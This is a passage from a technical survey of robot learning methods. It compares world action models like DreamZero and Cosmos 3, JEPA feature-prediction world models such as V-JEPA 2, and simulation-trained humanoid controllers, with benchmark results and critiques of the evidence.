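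Ye and colleagues also tested whether DreamZero could learn from video without any record of the motor commands. They filmed either people (12 minutes) or another two-armed robot, the YAM (20 minutes), doing nine of the new tasks, and mixed this footage into further training. Average progress rose from 38.3% to 54.3% with the human videos and to 55.4% with the robot videos. If the approach holds up at scale, it could be the best argument for WAMs, since there is vastly more video of people than of robots. But the evidence so far is weak. Based on the reported errors, each gain is less than one and a half times its own standard error, if the results are independent. The footage also showed the same tasks used in the test, so they were new only in that the network had no actions for them. And the comparison didn't include a model given the same extra training without the new footage.

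In a last experiment, Ye and colleagues adapted DreamZero from the AgiBot to the YAM using 55 recordings, about 30 minutes of play data. The robot could then follow instructions to pick up objects that weren't in the recordings, such as pumpkins, teddy bears and paper bags. That is remarkably little data for a new robot. But the two robots look alike, with two arms and simple grippers. The paper also gives only examples, without a success rate or a comparison with a VLA.

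### How fairly the VLAs were trained

Two versions of each VLA ran on the AgiBot. One started from VLM weights with no robot training, because DreamZero also started without any. The other started from the developers' released weights, already trained on thousands of hours of robot data. Both versions then trained on the same recordings as DreamZero, with the same number of steps and the same number of examples per step. The versions without earlier robot training scored close to zero, so the table above uses the stronger ones, which had the advantage of more robot data than DreamZero.

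The comparison gave DreamZero more computation for the same number of steps, because its network is several times larger and has to process video. To check whether size explained the result, Ye and colleagues built larger VLAs, with five and 14 billion parameters, by taking the first half of the layers of two bigger VLMs and attaching an action module. Both scored 0% on the easy pick-and-place tasks, often hovering near an object without touching it. This might mean that VLMs can't learn from such varied data, as Ye and colleagues believe, but a flaw in how they assembled or trained these models could produce the same score.

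Some of the gap on the AgiBot could also come from a training recipe that VLA developers had already improved on. If every policy trained on identical recordings, the VLAs were trained without the web images and questions that Physical Intelligence includes to preserve what the backbone has already learned. Ye and colleagues noticed that the VLAs often reached for an object and tried to grasp it whatever the instruction was. Driess and colleagues had described a similar problem in 2025, in which carelessly attaching an action expert made VLAs worse at following instructions.

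The Franka test avoids part of this problem because it used the version of π0.5 that Physical Intelligence had released for DROID. DreamZero scored 49% there against 33% for π0.5, so its lead shrinks from more than double to about one and a half times. This is probably the fairer estimate, though 40 trials are not many. It is still a real lead, and DreamZero's robot data came from DROID alone, while π0.5 had learned from many robots. DreamZero was also ahead of π0.5 in April 2026 on RoboArena, a public ranking based on blind tests.

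### When the predicted video is wrong

A policy that follows its own predicted video will also follow a wrong one, and according to Ye and colleagues, this caused most of DreamZero's failures. In one trial, the robot was told to pick up a marker and draw a line on a whiteboard. The predicted video showed it passing the marker from its left hand to its right, so it did that and drew nothing. In another, the Franka arm had to open an oven before dealing with some bread. The video showed it picking up the bread first, so the arm reached the closed oven with its only gripper full and got stuck.

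Fan sees this close link as good news, because every improvement in video generation should then make robots better. The gap between the five- and 14-billion-parameter versions supports him. But the physics was sound in both of those videos, since passing a marker from hand to hand and picking up bread are both possible. The mistakes were about what the instruction asked for and which step had to come first, which language models are supposed to be good at. Levine's robot made a similar mistake when it put away a dropped plate dirty. Ye and colleagues conclude that DreamZero needs better language following and planning. It has only six seconds of visual memory, so for long tasks it would need either a much longer memory or a separate planner above it, which could well be a language model.

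Ye and colleagues also say that tasks needing sub-centimetre accuracy, such as putting a key in a lock, remain hard for DreamZero, though they note promising results from Cosmos Policy at millimetre tolerances.

In principle, a person or another program could look at a video plan before the robot moves, a safeguard that a list of motor commands does not offer. NVIDIA's newest policy lacks this safeguard by default because, to save time, it leaves the predicted video in compressed form and does not convert it into pictures while the robot is working.

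### Cosmos 3

That policy belongs to Cosmos 3, a family of models that NVIDIA released in 2026. *Cosmos 3* (2026), the technical report, describes one network with two halves. The first reads text and images and writes text, like a VLM. The second generates images, video, sound and actions by removing noise, and it can draw on the first half at every layer. The developers trained the second half on a huge collection of images and videos, then trained it further in a stage they call mid-training. A quarter of the mid-training data included actions, which came from cars, moving cameras, several kinds of robot and people wearing head-mounted cameras. The model learned to predict video from actions, actions from video, and both together.

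The team trained the 16-billion-parameter model, Cosmos 3 Nano, on DROID to make a robot policy. The policy predicts 32 actions at a time, about two seconds of movement, along with the video that should go with them. A four-billion-parameter version is small enough to run on a computer on the robot. The team tested the larger policy on RoboLab, a simulated benchmark of 120 tasks with instructions at different levels of detail.

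| Policy, after training on DROID | Normal instructions | Vague instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmos 3 Nano, with mid-training | 36.8% | 20.6% |
| Cosmos 3 Nano, without mid-training | 28.1% | 16.7% |
| π0.5 | 28.0% | 15.2% |
| DreamZero | 25.7% | 14.9% |

The rise from 28.1% to 36.8% measures the value of mid-training, because the two policies have the same architecture, size, DROID data and training budget. The gain most plausibly comes from mid-training's action data from many domains, but this is not certain because that stage also added carefully chosen videos of robots, driving and physical events. NVIDIA presents the rise as clear evidence that the improvement comes from the architecture, which this comparison can't show. It also can't show an advantage over VLAs, since neither policy is one.

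The other rows do include one, though under looser conditions, since each developer had pretrained its model differently. These results only partly fit Fan's account. Without mid-training, Cosmos 3 did no better than π0.5, which is probably much smaller but had far more robot experience. A strong video backbone made up for the missing robot data, but Cosmos 3 did not pull ahead until its developers added data about actions. Levine could reasonably cite this as support for his view that experience of acting matters most. Vague instructions, which should expose a weak grasp of language, lowered all four policies' scores by between 41% and 46%, so the VLA had no special advantage with language on this test either.

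Mid-training may help partly by making the model learn faster. On LIBERO-10, another simulated test, Cosmos 3 with mid-training scored 91.4% after 1,000 training steps, while the version without it scored 73.8%. After 2,000 steps, the scores were 97.4% and 95.2%.

### Fan's forecast

Fan expects robotics to repeat the history of language models. Developers would first train a model to predict the next state of the world, as they trained language models to predict the next word, then adapt it to useful actions, and finally improve it with reinforcement learning. He places DreamZero at the stage of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. DreamZero isn't reliable, but according to Sugi it gets the general shape of the motion right every time. Its average of 39.5% progress on new tasks makes "every time" doubtful, but the comparison with an early, unreliable model seems fair.

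He also predicts that recordings of robots under remote control will shrink to a negligible share of robot data within a year or two. Each robot can supply at most 24 hours of these recordings a day, and about three in practice. He thinks videos filmed from people's own point of view could reach ten million hours within a year. His evidence is EgoScale, an NVIDIA project that trained a policy on 21,000 hours of such video, followed by 50 hours of motion capture and only four hours of remote control. The policy's prediction error fell steadily as the hours of video grew. This is a strong argument for human video, but the work by Levine's colleague Suraj Nair suggests that VLAs can use it too.

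Fan's later predictions are bolder. He expects that in two to three years, across a wide range of activities, people won't be able to tell whether a human or a robot did the work. He is 95% sure that by 2040 robots will design and build their own successors, which he considers the last milestone in robotics. He bases the 2040 date mostly on symmetry. It took 14 years to get from AlexNet, the image-recognition network of 2012, to the AI agents of 2026, so he adds another 14.

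The claim that VLAs are finished was premature in 2026. Five months after the talk, Lee still found RT-2's basic architecture behind most of the robots in the current boom. Cosmos 3 also makes it less clear what the end of VLAs would mean. It is NVIDIA's own candidate to replace the VLA, yet half of it functions as a vision-language model. The developers froze that half while they trained the video generator, to preserve its understanding of language and images, and the robot policy keeps both halves. If the successors to VLAs look like this, Fan could turn out to be right about VLAs even though robots still use language models to interpret people's requests.

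## The case for predicting features instead of pixels

A video model like DreamZero has to predict the whole picture, including the parts that have nothing to do with the task. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until November 2025, thinks this is a mistake. LeCun (2022) proposed an alternative in a position paper on machines that learn how the world works and use that knowledge to plan. His model turns each image into features, numbers that describe it, and predicts only the features of what comes next.

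Advocates of predicting features argue that much of what a camera records is both unpredictable and useless for control. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the path of a moving object, which a model can learn to predict, with the exact position of every blade of grass in a field. Training penalises a pixel-predicting network for each misplaced blade, so the network uses capacity on grass. Levine makes much the same complaint about clouds, but his solution is text. LeCun considers language models a dead end, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). He wants the network to learn from video which details are worth keeping.

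### Learning features without collapse

LeCun calls this design a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Meta applied it to still images in 2023 and to video in 2024, and released V-JEPA 2 in June 2025. During training, software hides large blocks of a video clip. An encoder turns the visible parts into features, and a smaller network, the predictor, uses these features to guess the features of the hidden parts.

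The obvious way to train this pair fails. If the encoder outputs the same numbers for every video, the predictor is always right and the features are worthless. Researchers call this *collapse*. V-JEPA 2 avoids it with a method that Bardes, Garrido and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video*, had used for the first V-JEPA. Training minimises

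$$\bigl\lVert P_\phi(\Delta_y, E_\theta(x)) - \mathrm{sg}\bigl(E_{\bar\theta}(y)\bigr)\bigr\rVert_1 .$$

Here $y$ is the clip, $x$ is the clip with patches removed, $E_\theta$ is the encoder and $P_\phi$ is the predictor. The mask tokens $\Delta_y$ mark where the missing patches belong, and the double bars add up the absolute errors over those patches. The targets for the prediction come from $E_{\bar\theta}$, a second copy of the encoder whose weights are a running average of the first's past weights. The stop-gradient, $\mathrm{sg}$, prevents training from adjusting this copy directly, so training can't reduce the error by making the targets easier to predict.

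The copy still follows the encoder slowly, so the formula doesn't rule out collapse. Bardes and colleagues hypothesize that the slow average lets the predictor stay close to the best possible guess, so the encoder can reduce the error only by keeping more information about the clip. Researchers are still looking for cleaner methods. *LeVJEPA* (2026), for example, proposes video pretraining "without the heuristics".

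Bardes and colleagues also trained two networks of the same size on the same videos, one to predict features and the other to predict pixels. With the networks frozen, the feature version recognised 73.7% of actions in Kinetics, a test where the objects in view are often enough to identify the action, and the pixel version recognised 68.6%. The feature version had almost no advantage (66.2% against 66.0%) on Something-Something, which requires attention to motion, the information a robot needs most.

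V-JEPA 2 scaled the method up to an encoder with a billion parameters, trained on more than a million hours of internet video without captions. Its features are useful for predicting what people will do next. A small classifier trained on them predicted the next action in kitchen videos that stopped one second before it began. Its top five guesses included the right action 39.7% of the time. The best earlier system, which used a language model and had eight billion parameters, scored 27.6%.

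### Planning towards a photograph

Internet video doesn't record what a robot's own commands do, so Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, with 300 million parameters, on less than 62 hours of recordings from DROID. The predictor takes the current features, the position of the gripper and an action, and outputs the features of the next frame, a quarter of a second later. The action is seven numbers for the change in the gripper's position, rotation and opening. The team did not filter out failed attempts. A world model can still learn from a fumbled grasp what that movement leads to, although a robot trained to imitate it would learn to fumble.

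The result, V-JEPA 2-AC (for "action-conditioned"), predicts but does not choose. A separate search picks the actions by minimising

$$\mathcal{E}(\hat a_{1:T}) = \bigl\lVert P(\hat a_{1:T};\, s_k, z_k) - z_g \bigr\rVert_1 ,$$

where $\hat a_{1:T}$ is a candidate sequence of $T$ actions, $s_k$ is the gripper's present state, $z_k$ holds the features of the current image and $z_g$ those of a goal image. The best sequence is the one whose predicted result differs least from the goal.

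To have the arm reach for a cup and grasp it, someone first supplies a photograph of the gripper holding the cup. The encoder turns the photograph and the current camera view into two grids of 16 by 16 patches, with 1,408 numbers per patch. The planner then draws 800 random movements, none longer than about 13 centimetres, and the predictor computes the features that each would lead to. The planner keeps the movements whose predicted features are closest to those of the photograph and centres the next 800 draws on them. After ten rounds, it takes the average. This procedure is called the cross-entropy method. The robot makes that movement, takes a new picture and plans again. Moving towards the cup reduces the difference in features most while the gripper is far away, and closing the fingers reduces it most once they are around the rim.

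Because the robot replans after every movement, the predictions only have to be roughly right. In one reaching test, the correct movement was ten centimetres, but the planner gave its best score to a movement of about five, which still moves the arm in the right direction. In all three reaching tests, the gripper ended up within four centimetres of its target.

The planner looked only one movement ahead in these tests, which is a problem for pick-and-place. To deliver a cup, the gripper may first have to move away from its position in the final photograph. Assran and colleagues therefore supplied three photographs, which showed the object in the gripper, near its destination and in place. The planner switched from one to the next after a fixed number of steps.

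### How the robots did

Assran and colleagues tested V-JEPA 2-AC on Franka arms in two laboratories that do not appear in DROID, with ten trials per task in each. They compared it with Octo, which they had fine-tuned on all of DROID to accept goal images. In the second laboratory, they also compared it with an early seven-billion-parameter video generator from NVIDIA's Cosmos family, which they had fine-tuned on DROID and used with the same kind of search.

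| Task | Octo, both labs | V-JEPA 2-AC, both labs | Cosmos, lab 2 | V-JEPA 2-AC, lab 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Grasp cup | 15% | 65% | 0% | 60% |
| Grasp box | 0% | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| Move while holding cup | 15% | 75% | – | – |
| Move while holding box | 70% | 75% | – | – |
| Pick and place cup | 15% | 80% | 0% | 80% |
| Pick and place box | 10% | 65% | 0% | 50% |

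These are good results for 62 hours of robot data and no practice in either room, but they are not evidence against VLAs, because Octo has no VLM backbone. Surprisingly, the robot picked up and placed the box in 65% of trials but grasped it in only 25% when grasping was the whole task. The extra photographs may have helped in the longer task, and with 20 trials per task, chance could account for some of the gap.

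On the same gaming card, Cosmos needed four minutes to choose each action, while V-JEPA 2-AC needed 16 seconds even though it tried ten times as many candidates. V-JEPA 2-AC therefore used about 1/150 of the computing time per candidate. This strongly supports LeCun's claim that predicting pixels takes a lot of computing, for this kind of planning. The success rates are weaker evidence of which model predicts better, because Cosmos searched far fewer candidates. DreamZero avoids most of this planning time by generating its actions directly instead of searching through hundreds of candidates. But 16 seconds per action is still slow, because the 18 steps of a pick-and-place take nearly five minutes.

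V-JEPA 2-AC had no language model in its control loop, since a photograph of the goal replaced the instruction. This suits a laboratory better than a home, where people would not want to photograph the result of a task before asking for it. Assran and colleagues name language goals as future work. They also had to try several camera positions by hand to find one that worked, because the model has to infer the direction of the arm's axes from the picture alone. A language-based policy that generates its own goal images, as π0.7 does, could supply the picture, and a latent world model could work out how to reach the goal, though the language model would then still determine what the robot does.

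### V-JEPA 2.1 and AMI Labs

*V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, March 2026) reported that a new encoder raised the success rate for grasping by 20 percentage points over V-JEPA 2-AC. TechTalks' *Why Meta's V-JEPA 2.1 model is a massive step forward* (2026) attributes the gain to better depth perception. Robots with earlier encoders had closed their grippers too early or opened them while carrying something. V-JEPA 2's training scored only the hidden patches, so the encoder could represent the visible ones poorly, and it blurred details such as the boundaries between objects. The new training scores every patch, at several layers of the network, and uses 163 million images and videos. This fixed the weakness, but the weakness is still a problem for LeCun's argument, because training that let the encoder discard details had removed some that a gripper needs.

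LeCun now pursues the idea at his own company, Advanced Machine Intelligence, or AMI Labs. It raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before it was three months old, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). NVIDIA is among the investors, so it has now put money into latent world models as well as VLAs and WAMs. AMI's mission statement, reproduced by Conffab, describes systems that plan by predicting the consequences of their actions, and lists robotics among their intended uses. But *Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs*, an encyclopedia entry, says that nobody expects a saleable product for around five years. Michael Rabbat, who worked on V-JEPA 2 and is now a vice-president at AMI, said in September that the company was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of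 secrets* (2026).

### Feature prediction inside VLAs

Other researchers have found a quicker use for V-JEPA, which is to help train a policy that keeps its language backbone. *VLA-JEPA* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the VLM Qwen3-VL. During training, the VLM gets the current images and an instruction, and outputs a few tokens that summarise what is about to change. A small world model combines those tokens with V-JEPA 2 features of the frames so far to predict the features of future frames. The prediction errors train both the world model and the VLM. The VLM never gets the future frames as input, because it could then pass them along instead of learning what causes the change. This stage needs no motor commands, so it can use human videos. The policy skips the prediction when the robot is running, as *LEON* (2026) confirms, so the prediction adds no delay.

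On LIBERO-Plus, a simulated test that varies conditions such as lighting, camera angle and the wording of instructions, VLA-JEPA scored 79.5% when its training included 220,000 human videos and 62.9% when it didn't. On the Google robot in SimplerEnv, another simulated test, it scored lower with the videos (65.2%) than without them (78.4%). Sun and colleagues left π0.5 out of their LIBERO-Plus comparison, but a later paper reports a score of 84.5% for it. On a real arm, VLA-JEPA beat π0.5 on familiar tasks and on rearranged objects, but came second on new tasks. It picked up the wrong object more often, while π0.5 more often moved outside the arm's safety limits. After a missed grasp, VLA-JEPA would reopen its gripper and try again, which neither π0 nor π0.5 did. Sun and colleagues think it learned this from the human videos.

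The later paper, *JEPA-WAM* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2026), combines a frozen V-JEPA 2.1 encoder with a language model of only half a billion parameters. The policy learns to predict features that describe the present and future frames together and, despite its name, contains no video generator. It scored 79.2% on LIBERO-Plus. Replacing two standard image encoders with V-JEPA 2.1 raised the score from 73.2% to 77.0%, and adding feature prediction contributed the last 2.2 points. V-JEPA thus helped more as a vision encoder than as a model of the future, which fits the finding in *VLM4VLA* that the vision encoder is the weak part of a VLM.

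Lin and colleagues then added the same training signal to π0.5. Its LIBERO-Plus score rose from 84.5% to 86.3%, ahead of Being-H0.7, a policy that also predicts features. On five real two-armed tasks, its average score rose from 77.5% to 90.3%, and from 72.5% to 84.7% when the background or the objects' positions changed. If gains of that size hold up elsewhere, feature prediction is at least as likely to improve VLAs as to replace them. Its main limitation is that the predicted features depend little on the instruction, so the signal may help less when different instructions call for very different actions in the same scene.

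Newer designs give the features a larger role. *JEPA-VLA* (2026) feeds them to the policy as an extra input. *PLaW-VLA* (2026) keeps predicting future features while the robot works and passes them to the part that chooses actions. In *Juno* (2026), the world model continues to learn from the robot's successes and failures after training.

### Majumdar's forecast

In *Should we predict pixels for world models in robotics?*, Anirudha Majumdar, a roboticist who has worked with video models, wrote in early 2026 that roboticists broadly agreed that world models would replace VLM backbones in general-purpose policies. He expected video models to lead among world models for another two to three years. On a horizon of about five years, he would bet on JEPAs, which predict features instead of pixels, as "a critical component".

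Majumdar once found LeCun's argument convincing on its own, but changed his mind about the near term after using Google's Veo to evaluate robot policies. Predicting the next frame is a clear task with standard measures of quality, whereas a JEPA's training error may be a poor measure of how useful its features are. Engineers can also test a policy in a video model instead of the real world, because the model generates the complete images that most policies need as input. They can edit a new object into the first frame to see how the policy copes, and use a VLM to check several generated videos and discard the unrealistic ones.

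His main reason is commercial. Film-makers and social media companies will pay for better video generators whether or not robots use them, just as the games industry paid for the depth cameras that roboticists later adopted. JEPAs have no comparable market. Majumdar thought AMI might raise enough money to make up for this, and it has raised a billion dollars so far.

Long time horizons favour JEPAs. Robotics video models perform poorly beyond 20 to 30 seconds, and objects in their videos duplicate or vanish. Majumdar thinks predicting every pixel for several minutes is extremely hard and unnecessary. Most robot research still concerns tasks that take seconds, so he expects this advantage to matter only once basic manipulation works. V-JEPA 2-AC hasn't demonstrated the advantage yet, since its errors also build up over long predictions and it needed photographs of the intermediate steps for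 a simple pick-and-place task.

Majumdar considers it an open question whether predictable features are also useful, since a constant is perfectly predictable but carries no information. He is encouraged by DINO, an image encoder trained in a similar way, whose features work well for many vision tasks. In *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) have since tested this more directly by training the same VLA to predict different kinds of features. Predicting V-JEPA 2.1 features gave the largest gain on LIBERO-Plus in one design, but in another it made the policy worse than no prediction. The features that helped in all four designs came from DINOv3 and from SigLIP, which learned from images paired with text. So far, features shaped by language seem at least as dependable a target as features learned from video alone.

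Majumdar doesn't expect JEPAs to simply replace video models. A single network can learn to predict both features and pixels, and some researchers already use a latent world model to improve a video model's output during generation.

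## The case for controllers trained in simulation

Most of the policies covered so far control arms. A bad prediction usually just makes an arm miss its target, but it may make a humanoid fall over. Engineers therefore developed walking and balance separately, using controllers trained in simulation without web pretraining. *VIRAL* (Xue, Ben et al., 2025) calls this the de facto approach for legged robots. The approach's boldest supporters expect it to work for hands as well.

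### Why walking took a different path

The most obvious reason to train in simulation is that robots fall. In *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Haarnoja, Ha, Levine and colleagues (2018) taught a real four-legged robot to walk by trial and error, but warned that the risk of damage makes it expensive to tune the method on real legged robots. A simulated robot can fall thousands of times, and the software puts it back on its feet.

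Walking is also fairly easy to simulate, because the equations for rigid bodies in contact describe a hard foot meeting hard ground reasonably well. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, 2021) trained a four-legged robot by modelling collisions only for its feet, shanks, knees and body. It did not have to simulate cloth, liquid or food. Scoring is also easy, because the simulator always has the robot's exact speed and posture.

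Balance also requires fast reactions. If someone pushes a robot while it is executing one of π0's action chunks, the commands may not change until the next chunk. A balance controller needs fresh sensor readings for every command, which favours a small network. *BeyondMimic* (Liao, Truong and colleagues, 2025) ran its controller on the robot's own processor in less than a millisecond per command.

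### How the training works

Rudin and colleagues' setup from 2021 is still recognisable in current work. They ran 4,096 simulated copies of ANYmal, a four-legged robot, on one graphics card. Each copy ran for 24 time steps, about half a second of walking, before the training algorithm updated the network they all shared. After 1,500 updates, which took under 20 minutes, the copies had collected about 34 days of experience between them. Earlier policies for rough ground had taken between 12 and 120 hours to train. A robot that crossed its patch of ground started next on a more difficult one, and a robot that fell well short went back to an easier one. The steps in the terrain rose from 5 to 20 centimetres as the difficulty increased.

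The reward at each step was the weighted sum of nine terms.

| Term | Weight | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the commanded speed | 1 | Standing still |
| Matching the commanded turn | 0.5 | Veering off course |
| Penalty for vertical speed | 4 | Bouncing |
| Penalty for rolling and pitching | 0.05 | Rocking |
| Penalty for joint speed and acceleration | 0.001 | Jerky movement |
| Penalty for joint torque | 0.00002 | Straining the motors |
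| Penalty for changing the joint targets | 0.25 | Jitter |
| Penalty for collisions | 0.001 | Hitting things with knees and shanks |
| Reward for time each foot spends in the air | 2 | Shuffling |

The weights look odd partly because the terms have different units. The first two terms use the formula $\exp(-\lVert v^*-v\rVert^2/0.25)$, where $v^*$ is the commanded velocity and $v$ is the actual velocity. A robot that matches the command scores 1. If the command is one metre a second, a robot moving at half that speed scores 0.37, and one standing still scores 0.02.

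Even for walking, the reward needed tuning. The policy often dragged a leg or held its body too high or too low until Rudin and colleagues adjusted the reward's weights. Cassie, a two-legged robot, needed an extra reward for standing on one foot before it would walk.

The algorithm that uses these rewards to improve the network is usually proximal policy optimisation, or PPO. A second network, the *critic*, learns to predict how much reward the robot will collect from its present state. If an action leads to more reward than the critic predicted, its *advantage* $\hat A_t$ is positive, and training should make that action more likely. PPO maximises

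$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\min\bigl(r_t(\theta)\,\hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_t(\theta),\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\bigr)\right], \qquad r_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid o_t)} .$$

$\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that collected the data, and $\pi_\theta$ is the updated one. The ratio $r_t$ is the probability of choosing action $a_t$ after observation $o_t$ under $\pi_\theta$, divided by its probability under $\pi_{\text{old}}$. Rudin and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.2, so the score stops improving once a good action is 1.2 times as likely as before, or a bad action 0.8 times as likely. This keeps each update small, because data from the old policy becomes less reliable for evaluating the new one as the two diverge.

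No simulator matches a real robot exactly, so engineers vary the simulation, a technique called *domain randomisation*. A network that can cope with thousands of slightly different simulated worlds is more likely to cope with the real one. Rudin and colleagues gave each robot a different ground friction, added noise to its sensor readings and shoved it every ten seconds. But Liao and colleagues thought excessive randomisation had made movement worse in earlier work, so apart from random pushes, they varied only the friction, the calibration of the joints and the torso's centre of mass.

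Real sensors cause a further problem. ANYmal built its map of the ground from laser scans, and the map had enough errors that Rudin and colleagues limited the real robot to 0.6 metres a second. They planned to try the *teacher–student* method next. The teacher is a policy that trains with privileged information, which only a simulator can supply, such as the exact position of a door handle. The student gets only what real sensors would provide. While the student controls the simulated robot, the teacher labels each situation with the action it would have taken, and the student learns to imitate those labels. Many of these situations result from the student's own mistakes, so it also learns to recover from them, which ordinary imitation teaches poorly. (A lighter version gives the privileged information only to the critic, which the finished robot does not need.)

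The trained network then runs on the robot, usually without further training. It outputs target positions for the joints, and simple motor controllers convert them into torques.

### One reward for thousands of motions

Each new skill used to need its own reward, because a reward for walking does not teach a robot to dance or get up off the floor. *Motion tracking* removes most of the work of designing these rewards. Engineers record people with motion capture, adapt the recordings to the robot's proportions and reward the robot for matching them. In BeyondMimic, the reward compares the position, orientation and speed of selected body parts with the recording. The only penalties are for joints near their limits, jittery commands and collisions between parts of the robot's own body. With the same settings for every motion, Liao and colleagues got a real Unitree G1 humanoid to do two cartwheels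 in a row and a jump with a full spin. Training started more often from the parts of a recording where the robot tended to fail. Without this, the policies never got through the longest and hardest recordings.

*SONIC* (Luo, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) scaled up motion tracking by training a single network on 100 million frames of motion, using 128 graphics cards for a week. On kinds of motion absent from the training data, success in simulation rose from 98.0% with 1.2 million parameters to 99.6% with 42 million, and the average error in joint position fell from 27.7 to 23.8 millimetres. On a real G1, the largest network completed 123 of 124 motions, running 50 times a second while the motors received commands 500 times a second. In simulation, at speeds of up to five metres a second, it stayed upright in 197 of 200 runs, compared with 86 for a specialised walking controller.

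For these success rates, a motion passed if the heights of the body, hands and feet stayed within 25 centimetres of those in the recording, so a robot could drift across the room and still pass. Luo and colleagues had also removed stair climbing and sitting from the data, because the robot could not perform the converted motions.

Humanoids can do cartwheels, but they still fail most of the time at moving around on the floor. *HoloMotion-2 Technical Report* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared several trackers in a newer, harder test of 2,500 unfamiliar motions. SONIC succeeded in 89.4% of all the motions but only 19.5% of those on the ground. HoloMotion-2, a controller from Horizon Robotics, scored 90.0% overall and 28.7% on the ground.

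HoloMotion-2 also shows how much practice adds to imitation. After learning only from a teacher, it averaged 48.9% across four categories of motion. Reinforcement learning raised the average to 76.8%. Much of this practice took place in a model of the robot's physics learned from simulator data, so controllers in this family can use world models too.

### Rivals or layers of one robot

A motion tracker needs a motion to track, and a VLA can supply it. Luo and colleagues connected NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5 to SONIC. Given a view of the scene, the VLA predicted a compact code of 64 numbers, which SONIC decoded into whole-body movements, and 14 more numbers for the hand joints. After training on demonstrations by people in virtual-reality headsets, the robot averaged 75% success on five tasks, with 10 to 20 trials each. The hardest task was to pick up a drinks can, walk to a bin, open the lid by stepping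 on the pedal and throw the can in, which the robot did in 60% of trials. When the VLA had to predict the body's pose directly instead of SONIC's code, the robot never succeeded at that task.

Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a similar stack in a commercial humanoid. The top layer interprets the scene and the instruction. The middle layer uses cameras and touch sensors to set targets for every joint 200 times a second, and the lowest, System 0, carries them out 1,000 times a second. System 0 has only ten million parameters and learned from over 1,000 hours of human motion in more than 200,000 parallel simulations. Figure says it replaced 109,504 lines of handwritten code. In the company's video, the robot spends four minutes unloading and reloading a dishwasher, and closes a drawer with its hip when its hands are full. But as The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts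 its hip into dishwasher duty* notes, Figure gave no error rate or number of attempts, and the dishes were plastic.

For now the two layers mostly divide the work, since neither can do the other's job. A better lower layer also makes a VLA more useful, as in the drinks can example. It would help a WAM too, since a WAM could presumably learn to predict the same 64 numbers. Jim Fan helped to supervise the SONIC project, so he is unlikely to regard such controllers as tied to VLAs.

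Controllers trained in simulation may compete with VLAs because they are taking over more of the work. HoloMotion-2 can follow targets for just the pelvis, wrists and ankles, updated as rarely as once a second, and it generates the rest of the posture and the footwork itself. With such sparse targets, its average position error in simulation was about six centimetres. This leaves less for a VLA to do, and a simpler program can sometimes handle what remains. For boxing, HoloMotion-2 takes its targets from a planner that responds to the opponent's movements. For table tennis, an extra input gives the predicted position where the robot should hit the ball, and the robot has sustained rallies of up to 18 returns.

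Household tasks still needed a separate policy that worked from camera images. Liu and colleagues trained one on 700 demonstrations of fetching water from a refrigerator and 1,300 of delivering clothes. With HoloMotion-2 carrying out the policy's commands, the robot succeeded in 80% of trials at fetching water and 85% at delivering clothes, with 20 trials per task.

Other researchers are trying to give language more direct control of the robot's body. SONIC can follow typed commands such as "dance like a monkey", because a separate model turns the words into human motion for it to track. *Commanding Humanoid by Free-form Language* (2025) proposes a large language action model with a unified vocabulary of motions. If this approach succeeds, language models could control the motors more directly than they do in today's systems. But a phrase alone can specify a dance much more easily than the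 location of a particular cup, and SONIC's text mode has no view of the room. It also still relies on a simulation-trained controller to keep the robot upright.

### Can simulation teach hands?

If reinforcement learning in simulation could also teach robots to handle objects, these policies would compete directly with VLAs. VIRAL is some of the best evidence that they might. Xue and colleagues trained a G1 entirely in simulation to walk between two tables, put one object down and pick another up, using only its camera and joint sensors. The real robot succeeded in 54 of 59 consecutive attempts and took 20.2 seconds per cycle. An expert remote operator with more than 1,000 hours of practice succeeded every time but took 21.4 seconds, while a beginner succeeded 73% of the time. VIRAL is also a layered system, but a policy trained by reinforcement learning, rather than a VLA, sends commands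 to an existing whole-body controller.

A related project taught the same model of robot to open doors. *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer* (Xue, He et al., 2025) reports that the project's policy, DoorMan, succeeded 83% of the time on real doors, compared with 80% for expert operators and 60% for beginners. Varying the appearance of the simulated doors and lighting was essential. Success ranged from 5% to 20% without it, depending on the type of door, and from 81% to 86% with full variation.

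These results suggest that training in simulation has an advantage over the imitation learning that most VLAs depend on. A policy that learns by trial and error can find better movements than the ones a person demonstrates. Controlling a humanoid through a headset is awkward, and a policy trained to imitate recordings made this way will probably move awkwardly too.

The method is also improving. In *VIRAL* and the door project, a student learned from a privileged teacher, which can teach it actions that depend on information the student doesn't have. *One Phase Is Enough* (Marangola, Bronars and colleagues, 2026) dropped the teacher and trained the camera policy directly by reinforcement learning, using a fixed, pretrained image encoder. On a task that involved inserting a peg into a hole with two millimetres of clearance, the direct policy and the student scored about 82% and 79% in simulation,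 but 67% and 23% on a real arm. The difference barely appeared in simulation, so good simulated results alone are weak evidence that a policy will work on a robot. *Counterfactual Video Generation Enables Scalable Humanoid Loco-Manipulation* (2026), in which a person still steers the robot with a joystick, combines the two methods. Its student relies more on imitation early in training, and by the end 90% of the weight is on reinforcement learning.

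*DexSim2Real* (2026) reports an average real-world success rate of 78.2% for robot hands across six tasks, with no real demonstrations. It uses a foundation model, a large pretrained network, to adjust how the simulation is randomised. In picking up and placing objects, success fell by 4.5 percentage points from simulation to reality, compared with 21.7 points for ordinary randomisation.

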